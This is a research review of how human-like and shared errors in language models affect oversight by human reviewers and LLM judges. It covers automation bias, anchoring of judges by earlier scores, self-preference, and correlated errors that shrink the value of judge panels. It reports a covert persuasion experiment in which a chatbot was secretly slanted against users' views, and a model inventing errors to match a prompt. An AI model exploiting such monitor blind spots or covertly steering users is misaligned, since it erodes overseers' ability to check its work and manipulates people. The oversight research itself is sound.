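*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no relationship, in most of its datasets, between how hard questions were for language models and human measures of difficulty. Similarly, in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), the short-answer questions on which human markers disagreed most were not reliably the ones that models marked badly. For example, models had trouble with children's spelling, which may not be a problem for a teacher.

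These correlations are not directly comparable with the phi of 0.41, because averaging over many people or many models cancels out random slips. This usually makes a correlation higher than it would be between one reviewer and one model. The low figure for the puzzles is more striking because it is also based on averages over people.

### Asking a model to err differently

If people and models err on the same questions too often, a developer could try asking the model for a different view. Byun and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* using forecasts, where an error has a size and a direction. Two forecasters' errors are positively correlated if they tend to be in the same direction on the same questions.

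They first worked out when a person can safely use a model's forecasts without knowing exactly how good they are. The person starts with their own forecast and adds a small fraction of whatever in the model's forecast they couldn't have predicted from their own. A fraction that is certain to reduce the average squared error exists only if

γ < δ × Var(h | θ) / Var(h)

Here h is the person's forecast and θ is the true value, so the ratio is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. The person must assume that the covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth is at least δ, and that the covariance between the model's errors and their own is at most γ. If δ is 0.4 and the ratio is 0.25, γ has to be below 0.1. A more accurate person has a smaller ratio, so for the same δ, γ has to be lower. If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, the condition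 holds whenever δ is positive.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the people's and models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. When they predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. The first figure overstates how similar their judgement is, because the questions resolve to yes or no. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be 50 points too low when an event happened and 50 points too high when it didn't. The social science figure is probably a better guide to shared misjudgement.

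Prompts asked the model to correct for likely human errors, argue against the obvious answer or use different information, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Asking the model to correct for human errors raised the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.995. One possible reason is that models are poor at predicting where people go wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard questions were for students had a correlation of only 0.34 with actual difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Models also agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

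The one success came from asking the model for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, which moved the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. This also raised the mean squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining these forecasts with the human ones gave an error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 for combining the human forecasts with the model's ordinary ones and 0.0052 for the human forecasts alone. This small gain fits the earlier calculation, in which a less accurate model with an opposite bias was the better second opinion.

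### Forgetting different things

Human reviewers forget details that a model retains. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models. People repeated about seven digits in order on average, while every model repeated twenty. If an overseer loses track of a figure in a long file, the model is therefore unlikely to have forgotten it for the same reason. However, remembering twenty digits doesn't guarantee that a model will use every detail of a long document correctly.

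Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models forget like people. In one version of the tests, they told each model to imitate a person with limited memory, and in another, they made it answer from a summary with only four entries. Both changes brought the models' scores on the digit test closer to human scores, but the models made different mistakes than people did. When models imitating a person got a sequence wrong, they typically changed one or two digits in the middle, and 87 percent of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent of people's. Models working from a summary often cut the sequence short.

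The researchers also measured how often one error followed another. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for models imitating a person and 94 percent for models working from a summary. A developer who matches a model's error rate to a person's therefore has not necessarily made its errors human-like.

### The same kind of error or the same errors

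Most tests for human-like bias measure how strongly a model shows a particular bias, but a reviewer can show the same bias just as strongly on different questions. Suppose a reviewer and a model each make an anchoring error on 20 of 100 files and judge the rest correctly. If they err on the same 20 files, κ is 1 and the reviewer can't correct any of the model's errors. If they err on different files, κ is −0.25 and the reviewer is right about every file the model gets wrong. Such a test would give the same result in both cases.

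The puzzle experiment comes closest to the second case, which best supports the view that human-like errors make oversight easier. A reviewer who knows that people settle for partial rules would know to check the model's rule against the last example, and could often solve the puzzle the model failed.

Anchoring is more likely to produce the same errors in a person and a model. Which partial rule a solver settles on probably depends on what they try first, which can differ between the two, whereas an inflated quote in a file pulls every reader's estimate in the same direction. None of these experiments used questions written to trigger anchoring or framing, so a phi of 0.41 could be too low for a cost estimate based on such a file. It could also be too high for a framing question if the model leans the opposite way from the reviewer, as Kraishan's models did.

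## What reviewers do with a biased model's answer

Reviewers usually read the model's answer before forming their own, which can lead them to share errors they would otherwise have avoided. For example, Shi and colleagues' raters corrected far fewer of a model's mistakes after seeing its suggestions. Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias can all contribute, and each makes the others harder to overcome.

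### How one answer sways a reviewer

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's answer. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in doctors who used decision software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission by missing a drug interaction because the software didn't mention it.

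Suppose a building should cost $100,000, but a contractor's inflated quote has pulled the model's estimate up to $130,000. A reviewer who hasn't read the quote, and would have said $100,000, should notice the $30,000 gap. But the model's figure also anchors the reviewer. If it pulls their estimate halfway, which is about the usual strength of anchoring in people, they will say $115,000 and the gap will shrink to $15,000. Confirmation bias then leads them to look for reasons the building might be expensive. If they still come across a cheaper comparable building, automation bias makes them more likely to dismiss it.

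The reviewer in this example shared no bias with the model at the start. An error that no human would have made can spread the same way if it looks plausible. Reviewers could avoid the anchor by telling the model their own estimate first, but a sycophantic model might then agree with it. They can avoid both problems by writing their estimate down first and keeping it from the model.

People may also resist a machine's arguments less than a person's. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their view. Some believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with an AI because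 they think its position is fixed. Reviewers need to think of objections even though they don't need to persuade the model, and the experiments suggest that people think of fewer when the other side is a machine.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence of automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers put clinically significant errors into one group's suggestions, while the other group's contained no errors. The group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the difference between the groups.

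The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. A study of 223 healthcare professionals suggests it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that their diagnoses were significantly less accurate with wrong recommendations from an AI than with no advice.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

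| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. A hospital that measured its staff's accuracy only on cases the AI gets right would learn little about who could catch the AI's mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents reading written cases. Residents further along in their training were much less susceptible to automation bias, although a larger study would have to confirm this.

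These studies varied whether the advice was right but not whether its errors were human-like. They show that people often accept plausible wrong answers of any kind. This somewhat weakens the case for human-like errors, because a familiar type of error is easier to catch only if the reviewer is looking for errors.

### Cross-examining a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can oversee a model on questions they know little about. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers chose the questions so that an OpenAI model from 2023, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. They gave their own answer, questioned the model for as long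 as they liked without using the web, and then answered again. The instructions suggested ways to detect the model's mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and checking whether it contradicted itself.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the model alone scored 75 percent. They would have done better by simply accepting its answers. The reported figures imply the following breakdown:

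| | Model's direct answer right | Model's direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 576 | 192 |
| Participant's final answer right | about 473 | 72 |
| Participant's final answer wrong | about 103 | 120 |

Participants thus corrected 72 of the model's errors but gave wrong answers to about 103 questions that it had answered correctly. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when asked directly. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from its replies, so this kind of questioning corrected about a fifth of the model's errors. The rest were mostly slips and lucky guesses.

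The questioning helped participants partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On average, their odds on the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right, but they also rose about 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer, before they questioned it. Considering the opposite view is a standard remedy for confirmation bias. These participants' odds on the model's answer rose about threefold, compared with about fivefold for the others. They were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant benefit overall. However, they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

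The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, the method suits an overseer whose main job is to catch rare, serious errors. However, the probabilities these participants gave were less accurate overall, since someone who trusts a model that is right three times out of four will usually be right to be confident.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

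The participants in the first study spent only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 a question and gave them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time, and participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

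Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but good research should have lowered their confidence in the wrong ones. A later wave of participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer and showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, whether or not that claim settled the question. In one Lojban question, for instance, a reader could confirm most of the translation without checking the single word that distinguished the two options.

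Misleading evidence is another possible cause, besides confirmation bias. On some questions, the easily available evidence may point to the wrong answer, which would mislead an unbiased researcher as well as GPT-4. Comparing these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would help separate the two explanations. Ten people worked without any AI, and their average accuracy was 73 percent, about the same as everyone else's. But two of the ten scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50 and 58 percent. Scores varied much less among people who had seen the answers, and clustered around GPT-4's own 75 percent. Ten people are too few to be sure, but this is what we would expect if the model's answers helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

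Half of the 106 participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Their accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 74 percent without the list. Experts judged only about 40 percent of the suggestions likely to be useful, so the lists may have wasted some of the participants' time.

A model's answer can sway a reviewer who hasn't seen it. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone asked to judge whether a capable model is safe can guess what the model would say, and may start out believing it because the model is so often right about other things. Hiding the answer would not prevent this.

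### Why an earlier experiment looked more hopeful

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a model did better than either people or the model alone, on both factual questions and reading comprehension. They suggested that participants' questioning helped expose the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who questioned the model more were right less often. Each extra message was associated with about 7 percent lower odds of a correct answer, and about 15 percent lower odds in a repeat of the experiment.

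Longer questioning probably didn't cause the errors, since people ask more about questions they find hard. But the pattern fits a much simpler strategy than cross-examination: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 percent of the questions and the model is right on 75 percent, regardless of what the person knows. The strategy gives

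0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

or 80 percent, which beats the model without anyone detecting a flaw in its reasoning. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the result is 96 percent, a gain of only one point. And if the model already knows everything the person knows, there is no gain at all. Recchia and colleagues therefore expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. On the reading comprehension questions, they found no link between the amount of questioning and accuracy, so this explanation doesn't account for the whole of the earlier result.

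Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues report, the review found that people and an AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone.

### Flaws that readers miss in an explanation

Many models explain their answers step by step, which should give a reviewer more to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice errors in these explanations. They took 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture, and had a model explain step by step why the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. They then removed a necessary step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. Each of 800 people read one explanation, said whether it contained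 an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the model.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some readers reported errors that weren't there, so the increase over the first row is a better measure of detection. A missing step raised reports of an error by only 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction and 51 for an invented detail. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. But when Park and colleagues examined explanations that six models wrote unaided, missing steps were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the explanations.

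A biased explanation may contain no false statements. A model that favours one conclusion can list accurate evidence for it and leave out the evidence against it. A reviewer who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong, and will notice the omission only by asking what evidence was left out. Reviewers who favour the same conclusion are less likely to ask this.

Readers who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as readers of flawless explanations did (4.08 compared with 4.21), while those who spotted it agreed less (3.30). Agreement might make people read less carefully, or finding an error might make them agree less. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because nobody recorded the readers' own verdicts beforehand.

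Readers also reported errors less often when explanations sounded confident, at 40.5 percent compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording. These rates include the flawless explanations, so part of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest when an explanation was missing a step, and readers trusted the confident explanations no less than the neutral ones.

### Bias that passes from the model to the reader

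A summary gives readers even less to check than an explanation does, because they may never see the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which Abeer Alessa and colleagues gave 70 people either product reviews or language-model summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52 percent after reading an original review. The university reports this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 percent.

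The study shows that a reframed summary can strongly influence its reader, but it doesn't show that summaries usually have this effect. The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed a review's tone, for instance from negative to positive. Across all the reviews, the models changed the sentiment in 26.5 percent of cases. Even if every such change moved buyers by 32 points in the same direction, and the other summaries had no effect, the average shift would be about 8 points. Three of the six models were also small, and none was recent.

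A biased model can continue to influence people after they stop receiving its advice. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants learned to classify pictures of tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. They then classified 60 samples, and some participants had help from what they believed was an AI. Its recommendations were right for 50 samples but always wrong for the ten with 40 percent dark cells, where the picture contradicted the advice. The advice still swayed the participants who received it, and they kept making the same mistake when they later classified samples without the AI.

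Vicente and Matute's task was artificial, and the "AI" was a fixed set of labels. But their result complicates the advice that reviewers should answer before they see the model's answer. Answering first protects reviewers from the model's influence on the current case, but not from habits they picked up from the model on earlier cases.

Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to an algorithm and back. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and leaned slightly toward "sad". An algorithm trained on their answers leaned further toward "sad", and new participants who saw its judgements became more biased. Their bias increased more than when people saw each other's judgements. This supports both steps of the loop described earlier, in which a model exaggerates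 a human bias and people then adopt the exaggerated version. However, the algorithm was an image classifier rather than a language model. Interacting with an accurate algorithm also made people more accurate, so people seem to learn from algorithms whether the algorithms are right or wrong.

### Evidence that the influence is limited

Outside these experiments, people can ignore a model or consult other sources, and two recent studies suggest that it then influences them much less. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that language models had affected forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro checked whether the forecasters' combined estimate had moved toward the forecasts of three language models.

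The estimate had moved toward the models' forecasts, but mostly because both were closer to what eventually happened. After accounting for this, it had moved only 2.3 percent of the way, with a 95 percent interval from −2.7 to 7.3 percent. This is consistent with no influence, but it is weak evidence against a small one, because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed.

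The timing is also a problem, because Spiro measured the later forecasts from February 2023, only two months after ChatGPT's launch, but used models such as GPT-4o that came out more than a year later. Forecasters could not have consulted those models, and an older one might have shifted their forecasts in a different direction. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to them, whereas an overseer who knows less than the model has more reason to defer.

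Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, forecasters and models tended to overestimate the chances of events in the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87 between their average errors. Both put the chances of technology events about 25 percentage points too high. Spiro concludes that the models had learned biases people already held. The evidence covers only five topics, and an unexpected run of events in one topic would make both look biased in the same direction. Still, it is a useful warning for anyone studying whether people pick up biases from models, since people can resemble a model because the model learned from people.

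The larger study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), is a field experiment. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

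The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point effect could be due to chance. Users of the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. Among those who did, the effect was still small, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, and people who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded. A typical mention was about 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation.

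These results are reassuring about biases that a chatbot introduces into conversations about something else, but less so about review, because a reviewer reads the model's answer to the exact question they have to decide. In a smaller test in the same study, which is closer to review, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view or was covertly instructed to be positive. The slanted version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can shift opinion when the user has to engage with the subject, though less than open persuasion does.

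### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

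Awareness alone may do little to stop reviewers from following a model's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was sometimes wrong, and the physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet both groups still followed wrong answers. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally goes further and requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But they could still make the same mistake if both have already seen the system's answer.

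## Biases of models that review other models' work

A model can produce answers much faster than people can read them, so developers often have an LLM judge check them first. The judge might score a draft, mark an answer right or wrong, or choose the better of two answers, and it costs far less than a human rater. Developers can use its verdicts to decide which answers to show users, send back for revision or use for training. The human overseer may then see only the scores, or only the answers that passed.

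When one model judges another's work, the judge's biases affect the evidence that the human overseer relies on. Suppose a contractor's inflated quote skews a model's estimate of a building's cost, and the judge has read the same quote and is skewed by it too. The overseer then sees an estimate that is too high with a good score beside it. An overseer who knows about anchoring could still find the quote in the file, but the good score makes checking seem unnecessary.

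### Judges that see an earlier score

Some systems send a rejected answer back for revision and then judge it again with the first score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score affects the new one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of fairly good quality, and eight other models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt gave no history, another said that the text was a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which software had picked at random from the range below 4. The text was the same in all three versions, so its score should have been the same too.

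Over 192,000 calls, adding the full history lowered the average score of seven judges by a statistically reliable amount.

| Judge | Change in score (0–5 scale) | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
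| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The last two changes in the pass rate could be due to chance. The effect was much smaller for code reviews (0.05 points on average) than for summaries, creative writing and factual answers (0.28 to 0.34 points).

Only some of this looks like human anchoring, in which a higher anchor produces a higher estimate. When GPT-4.1 judged one of the summaries, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, compared with the 0.4 to 0.6 typical of people. On a piece of creative writing, any earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 had about the same effect, lowering GPT-4.1's most likely score from 5 to 4. Here the judge seems to have responded to the text's earlier failure rather than to the number. This is partly defensible, since a failed first attempt is some evidence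 of a weak answer and the judge had no information that the scores were random. The attempt number may also have contributed, because it appeared only in the prompts that included a score.

Even if the judge's response is reasonable, an overseer who wants an independent second opinion gets one that partly repeats the first. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested this on 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22 percent of these mistakes when it judged the cases without the classifier's label, but only 11 percent when the prompt included it. Shi and colleagues' human raters showed a similar drop after seeing a model's suggestions. For the 219 cases that the classifier had labelled correctly, Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label, and its accuracy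 fell from 76 to 68 percent.

A majority's view or a respected source can also sway a judge's verdict. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites earlier findings that even reasoning models are susceptible to these bandwagon and authority effects, and evidence that having several judges debate an answer can amplify such biases.

### Error counts that follow the prompt

An overseer can also bias a judge by telling it what to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested how well six models found language errors in 123 passages, each containing three to seven. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. Given this four-error difference, the two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one. Their anchoring index was 0.82 to 0.94,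 about twice as high as in people.

The comparison with human anchoring is loose, because the prompt states that there are "exactly six errors" and then tells the model to find them. Yang notes that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following instructions. Either would mislead an overseer. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one real error when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it repeated that one and invented five more, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

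The two Gemini models hardly responded to the number, with shifts of 0.1 and 0.2. But they reported two or three errors too few regardless of the prompt, so their small shifts aren't clear evidence of better judgement.

Giving the models the true number of errors made them look better than they were. On 83 of the passages, a score based on how many errors they reported rose by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a score based on their actual corrections rose by only 0.04. Replacing the question "Does this text have errors?" with a statement that the text contained errors had less effect. It added about half an error to the counts of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and made no reliable difference to the other four models.

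### Preference for model-written text

An earlier score or a majority's opinion can also sway human reviewers, but people don't share language models' preference for text written by language models. Laurito and colleagues asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. Each model chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time.

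*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed these choices, along with similar ones about films and research papers, to test whether models favoured their own text in particular. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was to all the models and how much each judge favoured model-written text in general, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often. This difference could be due to chance. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

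Studies of newer judges have produced conflicting results on self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own text, nine were biased against it and three showed neither bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments to the judges' uncertainty. On close calls, a judge often picks the worse answer, which is sometimes its own. However, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The bias was slightly stronger when the judges could not see the models' names.

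Models may favour their own text because it is familiar to them. A model assigns a high probability to text like its own, and may score such text higher whoever wrote it. Familiarity can't be the full explanation, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference when it looked only at the texts most familiar to each judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own or another model's changed its score. People also favour candidates who resemble them, but not because they find the candidate's words easy to predict.

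The effect of option order on judges also doesn't follow a fixed human tendency. In the runs that recorded order, one judge chose the first description 11 percent of the time, and another chose it 92 percent of the time. An overseer can detect the order effect by swapping the options, and a preference for model-written text by comparing the judge's choices with people's. Anchoring is harder to detect this way if the people have seen the same number as the judge.

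### Judges that make the same mistakes

Having a different model act as judge doesn't help much if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this similarity with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It builds on error consistency, which treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. CAPA uses the same formula but counts only matching answers as agreement, and it takes into account the probability each model gives to each option:

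observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o)

expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The factor 1/(k − 1) is the chance that two independent wrong answers match.

In the earlier example, two judges were each right on 80 of 100 questions and both wrong on 10, which gave an error consistency of 0.375. If both judges are models that are certain of every answer, and each question has four options, CAPA is 0.42 if their wrong answers match on all of those 10 questions and 0.13 if they never match. This matters for oversight because a judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

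Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models deserve high marks and also resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions.

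This result doesn't require judges to have any liking for similar models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler kind of judge that marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own. For such a judge,

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose a judge marks a model's answers by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model on 60, including three that the judge gets wrong, so both are wrong on 17. If their wrong answers match on ten of these, the judge will give the model 67 marks (60 + 10 − 3), seven too many. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An overseer who uses a weaker model to check a stronger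 one should therefore expect the weaker model to reject some correct answers.

Models often give the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people's wrong answers would probably also match more often than chance, but the study didn't test people.

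Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models within five bands of accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Mistakes in the answer key might explain more of it. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be correct answers to mislabelled questions, and accurate models will agree on those. If the trend is real, it is bad for oversight, because people will rely on judges most when models become too capable for people to check their work unaided.

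Similar mistakes also limit what one model can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weaker model's answers, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had originally been less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A developer might hope to solve the problem by using several judges, but their number can be misleading. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges would be worth as much as a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ:

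effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors were correlated, with an average phi of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the formula used for this estimate, adding more judges with the same average phi could not raise that figure above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

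Measuring phi requires the right answers, which overseers usually don't have. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, avoid this problem by asking judges about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two judges each accept both, an overseer can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is true. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on how often both judges accept the same false claim.

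Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The method will find those six. In the other four, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the same as a correct verdict. This makes the method less useful against human-like bias, because a judge that accepts a claim for being believable will probably reject the opposite claim. Its answers will then be consistent, and the method will miss the error.

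Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models. Many tended to answer "yes", which makes contradictions more common, so the researchers corrected for this. After this correction, on three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could prove only 2 to 11 percent false without labels. To choose which agreed claims a person should check, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and ranked the claims by how close the classifiers were to classifying them differently. In the top tenth of one ranking, 23 percent of the claims were false, compared with 10 percent overall.

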